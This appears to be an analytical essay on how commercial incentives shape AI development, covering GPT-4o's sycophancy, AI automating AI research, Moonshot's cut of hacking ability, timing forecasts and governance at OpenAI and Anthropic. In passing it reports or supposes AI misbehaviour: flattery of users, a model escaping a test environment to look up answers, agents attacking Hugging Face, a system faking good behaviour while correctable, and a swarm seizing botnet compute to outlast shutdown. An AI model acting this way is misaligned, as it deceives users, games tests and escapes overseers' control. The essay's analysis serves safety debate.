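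Still, developers have a good reason to aim at replacing workers. Suppose an employer pays a claims handler $60,000 a year. Software that helps her do 20% more work is worth about $12,000 a year to the employer, while software that does her whole job is worth up to $60,000. Competition may push the price of either well below what it is worth to the employer. But helping workers isn't always the smaller market, because a tool that lets a scientist do something entirely new could be worth more than her salary.

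The same incentive discourages supervision. Say a task takes a worker five hours at $60 an hour, an agent can do it for $10, and checking the agent's result takes the worker an hour. The task costs $300 with a worker, $70 with an agent and a check, and $10 with an agent alone. The employer gains by skipping the check if the mistakes it would catch cost the employer less than $60 on average, even if they cost other people thousands.

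### Pleasing the user

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them excessively. It praised terrible business ideas and congratulated people who told it they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained on 2 May that it had added a training signal based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Along with other changes, this weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its scores looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The company's release checks included no specific test for flattery. That November, *The New York Times* reported that people in the trial had also been more likely to come back to the flattering version every day.

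*Incentives and Selection* asks for this kind of evidence. Nobody at OpenAI had to want a flattering model, because the training rewarded whatever users approved of and the trial then favoured the resulting model. The evidence doesn't show that training also favours a model that hides its goals, which is the claim the post finds least convincing.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly because the flattery was so obvious that users mocked it. Users may not object to milder flattery. Drexler warned in 2019 that AI services would have enormous scope "to please the people they harm". In a 2025 study, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford found that AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the model again, although those answers made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

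The strength of this pressure depends partly on how the developer makes money. A developer that charges a fixed subscription fee wants users to renew, but gains nothing from extra hours of chat, which add to its computing costs. Advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT in early 2026, makes those hours valuable. A business that pays for an agent to fix software has less use for compliments, though its staff may still prefer an agent that reports success.

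### AI that builds AI

AI developers also have much to gain from using their own models. Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 each per month, so a model that does part of a researcher's work is worth a lot to the company even if nobody else uses it. Such a model may speed up development of the next one too. A company that thinks it is in a race therefore has reason to favour skill at AI research over skills that would benefit the public sooner.

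Training methods also favour AI that writes programs and runs experiments. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or an experiment improved a score, so developers can give a model millions of practice tasks without paying a person to grade each one. Good judgement in a hospital or a school is much harder to check automatically.

Developers are already using models to make other models. The AI company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for its Inkling model, and Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, as Fortune reported. In its prospectus, Anthropic treats recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan.

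Drexler thinks specialised tools could automate AI research under human direction, without any agent that rewrites itself. That would be safer, but a developer gains more as the tools need less direction. Skill at AI research is also especially dangerous in a misaligned system, because the system could influence its successors. Outside customers provide little protection, because they never see the model and so can't complain about it.

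### When does safety pay?

Developers have good reason to fix faults that customers notice. Moonshot advertised that its Kimi K3.1 Pro model made false claims 8.3% of the time on the company's own stress test, down from 23.4% for the previous version (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A customer who uses the model every day will probably notice an improvement that large.

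Customers give developers less reason to fix rare faults than common ones. Suppose 300,000 businesses each give an agent 1,000 tasks a year. A fault that affects one task in 100 will hit each business about ten times, and many will complain or leave. A fault that affects one task in ten million will hit about 30 businesses a year, and the rest will have no reason to pay for a safer agent. But if each of those 30 failures could shut down a hospital or a power station, the rare fault might be the more important one to fix.

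Some faults may not show up in ordinary use. A misaligned system that understood its situation could behave well for as long as people were able to correct it. Customers would see a reliable product and be more willing to buy it than if its faults were visible. A rival that spent a year ruling out this danger would have no visible advantage to offer them.

### How much do developers spend on safety?

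Nobody has a reliable count of the people working on AI safety. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated in September 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy and other non-technical safety work. Anthropic now has about five times as many employees as the two groups combined. His estimate is more than a year old and depends on guesses about individual organisations. It also leaves out engineers who spend only part of their time on safety.

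The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022 were about safety. Counting papers gives a short paper the same weight as a $100 million project and leaves out work that companies keep private.

Companies' promises are also hard to use as evidence. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new safety team, for use over four years. If OpenAI's computing power tripled each year, that amount would have been about 7% of the total by 2024 and 2% by 2025. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team never received the promised computing power, and OpenAI broke up the team that month.

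Deciding what counts as safety spending is also hard. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company could put the whole cost under safety or under product development. A better measure would be what a developer spends on safety beyond what its customers would pay for. Accounting rules don't require companies to report anything like this, and outsiders would struggle to estimate it. Even this measure would miss some of the most important choices, because leaving out dangerous training data or delaying a release may cost little directly but a great deal in lost sales.

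### Moonshot's weaker hacker

Moonshot made such a choice in October 2026. Its Kimi models became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as they received more training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the exercises. This partly fits Carlsmith's idea that developers can get abilities they didn't aim for, although a model that practises security tasks will naturally learn something about hacking.

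Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, meaning Moonshot publishes the numbers that make it work and anyone can download and run it. Moonshot can't recall the model, and safeguards that make a model refuse requests are less dependable once other people control it. According to NIST, the US standards agency, official US and UK testers had already found that the predecessor, Kimi K3, attempted offensive hacking despite its safeguards. For the new model, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages of training and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

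It then tested the models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. A model had three attempts to take control of each program.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the security material left in | 90.5% |

Removing the security material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3 and is still very good at hacking, and someone who downloads it could try to train the missing skills back in. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing a model that pushed the limits of AI hacking. By its own figures it succeeded, since the released model scored 81% and DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7%. With the security material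 left in, Moonshot's model would have overtaken DeepSeek's.

Moonshot had some selfish reasons for caution. In July the White House had accused the company of using banned chips, and in August Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up answers online. A week before the release, China proposed export controls on AI tools that generate malware or find software flaws, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). A model that anyone abroad can download might be an obvious target for such rules.

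Moonshot probably lost few sales by cutting the model's skill at breaking into software. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, and most customers want help writing software. Security teams might have paid for the lost skill, but they are a small part of the market. Moonshot's decision is therefore good evidence that a developer will give up a dangerous ability when it loses little revenue by doing so. Giving up the ability to plan and work alone for days would be a much harder test, because customers are paying for that ability.

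## How incentives affect timing, and what happens when AI needs less human help

AI progress depends on growing spending, which investors fund when they expect a return. That expected return can stay high for years while nobody knows how dangerous the technology is. If these claims are right, worry about a catastrophe won't delay advanced AI much unless it also reduces profits or persuades governments to intervene.

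### Does progress need more and more money?

Developers improve their models partly by using more compute and partly by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. But they credited growing compute with most of the overall improvement, between 60% and 95%. Finding better algorithms also takes compute, since researchers need chips to test which ideas work.

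Progress can speed up for a while without a matching rise in total spending. Epoch AI fitted several curves to past results and compared how well they predicted results outside the fitted data. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, and at first they used little compute for it. A developer that uses 2% of its training compute this way can increase that share 25-fold, to 50%, by moving chips from other work. After that, moving chips can only double it. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. Progress at Anthropic hadn't slowed by October, according to METR.

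Spending and returns have risen together. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, equivalent to growing 81-fold in a year. By the third quarter, quarterly growth had slowed to about 47%, or a little under fivefold a year, which is still close to the fourfold yearly growth in the company's compute spending.

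Neither spending on AI nor the size of training runs can grow this fast for long. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together planned to spend roughly half a trillion dollars in 2026. If that sum grew two and a half times a year, it would reach nearly $8 trillion in 2029, about a quarter of current annual US output. Investors could pay that much only if AI were already earning enormous sums. Physical limits may allow more growth than financial ones. A 2024 study by Epoch AI concluded that a training run 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity and chips the tightest constraints.

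The last step, that returns stay high while the danger is uncertain, has been true so far. Investors bought Anthropic's shares after reading its warnings about extinction. Pressure from inside the companies hasn't stopped the funding either. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a slowdown on the same weekend that the company described how AI was speeding up its research.

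After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). On 7 August the company also found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of that drop, so nearly all the chips stayed in use.

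The timing argument works best for dangers that stay hidden or disputed until late, and is weakest after a disaster that everybody can see. If an AI system killed thousands of people, customers might leave and governments might close data centres, even though nobody would know the chance of extinction any more precisely than before.

### What a funding collapse does to a forecast

Forecasters have represented investment in different ways. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute a transformative AI system would need and when someone could afford it. She assumed the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would then double every two years up to 1% of US GDP. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, investment grows faster once AI has automated enough work for investors to take notice. Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model calculates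 how much investment would pay for itself.

To include a crash in a forecast like Cotra's, the forecaster has to lower the spending path by hand. In a model like GATE, investment falls when the expected return falls, so the forecaster has to explain why AI turned out less profitable than investors expected.

A simple calculation shows roughly how far the dates move. Suppose that spending on compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a dollar buys a third more compute each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful each year. Together these raise effective compute tenfold a year. If advanced AI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, it arrives in four years. The second column of results assumes that algorithms improve only twofold a year, because researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

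| Spending on compute | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve twofold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.5-fold a year | 4.0 years | 4.9 years |
| Stays flat | 6.6 years | 9.4 years |
| Falls by three quarters, then stays flat | 7.6 years | 10.8 years |

The loss of spending growth causes more delay than the crash itself. Flat spending delays the date by 2.6 years, and a sudden 75% fall adds only one more year if algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Existing chips would also remain after a crash, so the compute in use would probably fall less than spending. The delay gets much longer if scarce chips also slow the search for better algorithms.

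Flat spending also causes a shorter delay when advanced AI is closer. If advanced AI needs only 100 times today's effective compute, flat spending moves its arrival from 2 years away to 3.3 years away. A funding collapse in 2028 may therefore delay advanced AI less than one in 2026, unless the collapse happens because AI has stopped improving.

### What Moonshot could do without foreign chips

US controls on chip exports to China also give some evidence of how withholding an input affects timing. Under these controls, Chinese developers could still rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

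Moonshot was short of compute even before that. It paused new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model in July because it couldn't meet demand, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Nine days later, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted more of Nvidia's advanced chips for a significantly larger successor. In November, *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

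If the gap between Moonshot's major models goes from six months to twelve, the average age of its newest one rises from three months to six. That is a handicap for a company whose customers can switch easily, but Moonshot would be far from stopping. The twelve-month figure is also a forecast by people whose names and interests outsiders don't know. Moonshot might gain by exaggerating the harm if it wants Chinese chips or government money, or by playing it down when it talks to investors.

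Moonshot's case is weak evidence about when someone will first build superintelligence, because Moonshot isn't leading. Slowing a trailing company changes that date only if it affects the leader. American developers might relax a little with a bigger lead, or they might use the chips that Chinese customers can no longer rent.

### When AI does the research

The timing argument depends on progress needing people as well as money. Recursive self-improvement would reduce the need for people, because AI systems would take over more and more of the research.

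Whether AI's help with research makes progress explode depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose the next model takes 12 months, and each new model doubles the speed of research. If each generation takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the waits are 12 months, 9 months, just under 7, and so on, and any number of generations would arrive within four years. If each generation takes three times as much work, the waits are 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down despite the help. The waits in the first case can't keep shrinking forever, because even an AI researcher has to wait for training runs and new chips. Economists haven't agreed on which case is closer to the truth. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, many years of progress happen within months.

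OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Both companies are nevertheless automating more of their research, for the competitive reasons that apply to everything else they build.

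OpenAI's agents have become more useful. In October they finished, without human help, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varies a lot by type of work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

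OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. For example, if an agent finishes 60% of routine jobs and 10% of hard ones, raising the routine share of its work from 26% to 72% would raise its success rate from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agent. A shift that large seems unlikely. OpenAI's September report also found that researchers delegated longer and more ambitious tasks as the year went on, which should have lowered the success rate. So most of the rise probably comes from better agents, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

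People still make most of the decisions. In the months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. OpenAI staff complained about the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). When staff looked at ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people, but they said that the company's coding agent helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the agents in coming up with ideas.

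Anthropic uses a different measure, by which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, with a person supervising. The measure depends partly on Claude's own ratings, so it is best treated as a rough guide.

### How much faster is research going?

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. For well-defined tasks, METR's central estimate is 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, progress that used to take two years takes about 13 months.

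The figure depends heavily on which models and benchmarks go into it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change at Anthropic, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. However, nobody ran a controlled experiment, and progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier research.

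Controlled experiments have become hard to run. In August 2025, METR began a new trial comparing programmers working with and without AI tools. By the following February, METR (2026) considered the data unreliable, mainly because more and more programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The programmers who depended most on the tools may also have gained the most from them, so the trial probably understated the tools' effect.

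In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the argument the forecast most depends on. A curve that rose from 1% to 26% in six months could reach 90% quickly and then take years to reach 100%.

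### Why the last tenth of the work matters

Suppose a project takes 100 hours and an AI system makes half of the work instantaneous. The other 50 hours remain, so the whole project runs at most 2 times faster. If the system makes 90% of the work instantaneous, 10 hours remain and the limit is 10 times. More generally, if AI makes a share f of the work k times faster, the project speeds up by

1/((1 − f) + f/k)

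Speeding up 90% of the work eightfold, for instance, makes the project 4.7 times faster.

Researchers can gain more than this formula suggests when they can replace slow work with more of the fast work. Someone who can write code eight times faster might test ten versions of an idea rather than think hard about which one to try. In an example from METR (2026), coding used to take half of a researcher's time and now goes eight times faster. One standard economic model gives an overall gain of 8^0.5, or 2.83 times, while the formula above, which assumes a fixed mix of coding and other work, gives only 1.78. The 2.83 figure assumes that the extra code is as good as the old code, which may not be true, since OpenAI's own staff complain about "AI slop".

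Gains can also fall short of the formula. The tenfold limit assumes that everyone whose work AI takes over can move to the remaining tenth, but a good programmer may be poor at choosing research directions. Projects also spend time running experiments. If experiments on chips take 30% of a project's time and AI can't shorten them, the project can't run more than about 3.3 times faster, even if the human work takes no time.

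Checking AI's work also takes time. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts by its internal model a day after publishing them, and it revised fourteen others the same day. A company that produces ten times as many possible improvements to its models has to check which ones work and which ones are safe. It has a strong commercial reason to check whether they work, but less reason to check whether they are safe.

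AI can also remove a bottleneck that looked permanent. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. Something else then limits the pace of work, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as others disappear.

### Will AI keep people because it needs them?

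Some people take comfort from the fact that AI still needs human help. The idea dates back to at least 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule over people, but hoped the machines would be kind because they would need people to build, feed and repair them.

Today's AI systems need people. If everyone died tomorrow, power stations would soon stop and nobody would replace broken chips. A misaligned system that understood this would have a good reason not to kill anyone yet.

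An AI system that needs human help has a reason to delay acting against people, but only while the need lasts. A system that wanted to survive without people would have a reason to encourage automated factories and power plants, and plenty of people would build them anyway because they are profitable. The system may also need very few people. If it needed 80 million workers to keep its chips and electricity coming, it could do without 99% of humanity. Being needed doesn't guarantee kind treatment either, as slave owners needed the people they enslaved. A system might also misjudge its needs and find out too late that it couldn't run a chip factory without people.

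In other versions of this hope, an AI system might keep people as a backup that could rebuild civilisation, or study them to learn about its own origins. But a backup would need only a small population, and detailed records might be enough for studying the AI's origins.

### When institutions need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also start from the fact that people are needed, but find it alarming. They argue that governments and markets serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments rely on citizens for taxes, and on officials and soldiers to carry out their orders.

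People influence governments and companies deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott. They also influence them without trying, because a government that lets its workers starve loses tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' work, and a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to respond to its citizens.

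People could lose their say over where the economy goes without any AI system rebelling. A company that insists on human approval for each decision may lose to a rival that lets its AI decide, so it either copies the rival or goes out of business. Firms that grow rich from AI can then spend money to influence laws and public opinion. People might remain comfortable as they lose influence. In a worse case, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Making each AI system obey its owner wouldn't solve the problem, since every owner would still face the same competition.

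The argument depends on how closely a government's protection of people follows its need for them. Retired people do little paid work, yet they receive pensions and medical care in most rich countries. They have votes and families, and younger voters expect to grow old. But pensioners live among workers whom the government still needs, so we can't infer from their case what happens when it needs hardly anyone.

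Countries that depend on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing much labour. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The evidence fits a weaker version of the argument, in which losing economic importance is dangerous to people mainly where they have few other protections.

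In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei is more hopeful about money, expecting that rapid growth could pay for long-term income support or for accounts that give everyone a share of capital. People who owned part of the AI economy would have income even if nobody needed their work. They would still depend on a government to enforce their ownership, which also worries Amodei. He points out that trained soldiers are more likely than an automated drone army to object to unlawful orders.

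Butler's hope and the fear of gradual disempowerment both assume that being needed protects people. If that is right, the evidence favours the fear, because developers and their customers are paying to reduce their need for people. If it is wrong, people can't count on being needed to protect them, but laws and AI systems that really care about them might.

### When would refusing stop mattering?

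AI agents can make a researcher's refusal to do a job matter less. Suppose there is a 90% chance that someone else would do the job if she refused, and new agents raise it to 99%. The chance that her refusal leaves the job undone falls from 10% to 1%, so she has less reason to give up her salary. Researchers could once have prevented this by refusing together, since nobody would have been left to replace them, but that stops working when agents can replace the whole group.

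AI companies still need their research staff. In a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. If that answer is taken literally, a walkout by less than 40% of a team would hurt it less than losing the agents would. If agents later make everyone ten times as productive, a company could lose 90% of its researchers and still work at its old pace. To be effective, a strike would then have to be nearly unanimous or include the few people whose judgement the agents still lacked.

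Funders lose their power at a different time, when a developer has its chips and earns enough to run them. The developer can then carry on without new investment, though it can't easily grow. In the earlier calculation, effective compute still rises fourfold a year when spending is flat. Investors who want their refusal to matter therefore have to refuse before the data centres are built, when the danger is likely to be most uncertain.

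Suppliers can probably keep their leverage longest, because an automated researcher still needs chips, and a better factory designed on a computer still has to be built. But a chip company that refuses to sell more can't take back the chips it has already sold, which may work for years. An electricity company or a cloud provider can stop a developer immediately by cutting off service, as long as people control the shutoff and agree to use it.

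A misaligned system might also be able to do without the suppliers. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers). That would give the swarm compute without the owners' consent. Scattered home and office machines are much less suitable than a data centre for training a large model, but they might be enough to keep existing agents running after their developer had shut them down.

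Each job that AI agents take over leaves fewer people who could refuse to do the work. A company that needs 5,000 people has to keep most of them willing to work there. If it needs only 50, it can choose people who agree with its plans and pay each of them a hundred times as much.

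## Company structures meant to limit the profit motive

Some founders have tried to build caution into the company's structure so that it depends less on who works there. In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, the directors hire the chief executive, and the chief executive decides what to release. Anthropic pointed out in 2023 that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares. A director who wants to hold back a profitable model may therefore get no support from the shareholders, who can remove her.

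AI companies have tried four ways of changing this.

| Structure | What it changes | Who can stop a release | Who can remove them | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit parent | A board without shareholders controls the business | The nonprofit's directors | Their fellow directors | The directors, within charity law |
| Capped returns | Profit above the cap goes to the nonprofit | Nobody new | Nobody new | The nonprofit and its investors |
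| Public benefit corporation | Directors must weigh a public purpose as well as profit | The chief executive and the board, as usual | Shareholders | Usually a majority of shareholders |
| Trust that appoints directors | People with no financial stake choose some of the board | Those directors, if they have a majority | The trust | Whoever the trust's terms allow |

A cap on returns changes investors' incentives only when their returns are close to it. Suppose an investor can earn at most 100 times what she paid, and a risky release has a 60% chance of doubling the value of her stake and a 40% chance of wiping it out. If her stake is worth 50 times what she paid, the release raises her expected return to 60 times, so she wants it to go ahead. If her stake is worth 90 times what she paid, the cap limits her to 100 times even if the release succeeds. Her expected return is again 60 times, so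 she would rather wait. Without the cap it would be 108 times, and she would favor the release.

Public benefit status makes it hard for an investor to sue directors for choosing safety over profit. But in Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public purpose, and a majority of shareholders can turn the company back into an ordinary one. Elon Musk's xAI started as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had given up the status by May 2024. Anthropic thought this status was not enough, because it lets directors consider the public without making them accountable to it.

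### OpenAI's board uses its power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Donations couldn't pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. Formally, the board could stop any release by replacing the chief executive, and no investor could remove the board.

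On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors gave the staff and the public very little explanation. Microsoft, which had invested billions but had no seat on the board, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave (Fried and Reiter 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). Four days after the firing, Altman was returning and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

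Many of the employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the buyers might not have paid that much for a company in chaos. The employees also had other reasons to sign the letter, such as loyalty to Altman and anger at a board that wouldn't explain itself. Nobody knows how many would have signed without the share sale.

Investors had no vote, but Microsoft could make the employees' threat to resign credible by offering them jobs. An employee who resigns alone loses her colleagues, her projects and perhaps her income. Microsoft's offer let her keep most of these if the others came too. Although the board could replace a chief executive, it could not replace 700 employees at once.

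Helen Toner, one of OpenAI's directors, reportedly told executives that letting the company fall apart could be consistent with its mission. That is a reasonable position for a nonprofit board that thinks its company has become dangerous. But the staff would have continued much the same work at Microsoft, where the board had no authority, so carrying out its strongest threat, to let OpenAI collapse, would have stopped very little AI development.

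People still disagree about whether OpenAI's board fired Altman over safety. Fried and Reiter think safety was apparently part of the reason. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review instead found a breakdown in trust. Both could be partly right. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what the chief executive tells them. Whatever its reasons for removing Altman, the board never ordered the company to hold back a model.

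### What OpenAI changed in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove every director of the business and received 26% of the shares. Investors exchanged their capped stakes for ordinary shares, which ended the cap before it had much effect. The cap was meant for the case where OpenAI becomes extraordinarily valuable, and investors would now share gains that would once have gone to the nonprofit.

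The new release rules are more specific than the old ones. After an internal group assesses a model, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether it is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with California's attorney general, so it can't remove the committee's power as easily as it could change an internal policy. Fried and Reiter add that directors of the business must ignore investors' interests on safety and security matters.

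The people with these powers are not very independent of the business. When Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the foundation's board in September and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, thinks the 2025 settlement protects the public better than earlier proposals did, but she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who serve on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

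The restructuring did little to stop employees from threatening to leave together, which is what defeated the board in 2023, and they have far more money at stake than they did then. The committee's written authority would help it in a dispute over a single release, because it could halt the model without firing anyone. Staff may be less willing to resign over a three-month delay than over the loss of their chief executive. No such dispute has become public.

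### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic began as a public benefit corporation and later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five people who choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees hold no shares and get none of the profits, and Anthropic pays them only for their time. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose their own successors after notifying a committee of the board.

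The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust don't approve models. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic's contracts with the trust entitle them to advance notice of certain major actions, and they can ask for information. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the company can withhold some material, such as customers' secrets. They also say that the company and some large, long-standing groups of shareholders can enforce the trust's terms, but they mention no such right for the public, whom the trust is supposed to benefit.

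The trust's power comes mainly from electing four of the seven directors. The founders effectively choose the other three through a special share that gives them a majority of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree, this share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

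With four of the seven board seats, the trust's directors should win any vote if they stay united, but one of those seats has been empty for much of 2026. The trust's fourth director, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, joined in April, and another, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. In late October the board still had three directors from the trust and three others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the charter in force before the share sale let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could have decided an evenly split vote on a release that autumn.

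The trust also has less control over one of its four seats. When it appoints that director, or removes him without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and send it to an employee vote, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. If control of the board were closely contested, the board majority could therefore depend on employees whose shares might lose value.

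Even without shares, a trustee who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he was lenient with the company while he was a trustee. Barring trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust would remove much of this incentive.

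The trust has also lost much of its expertise in AI safety. Its first members in 2023 included Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's foundation board. The four current trustees come from global health, national security, economics and physics. Mowshowitz describes it as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees with these backgrounds may be excellent at noticing when a chief executive is evasive, but they would need help judging whether a test for misalignment is any good.

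### Who can get rid of the trust?

NPR reports that the founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and they win a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that if the trustees wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of further tests, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights".

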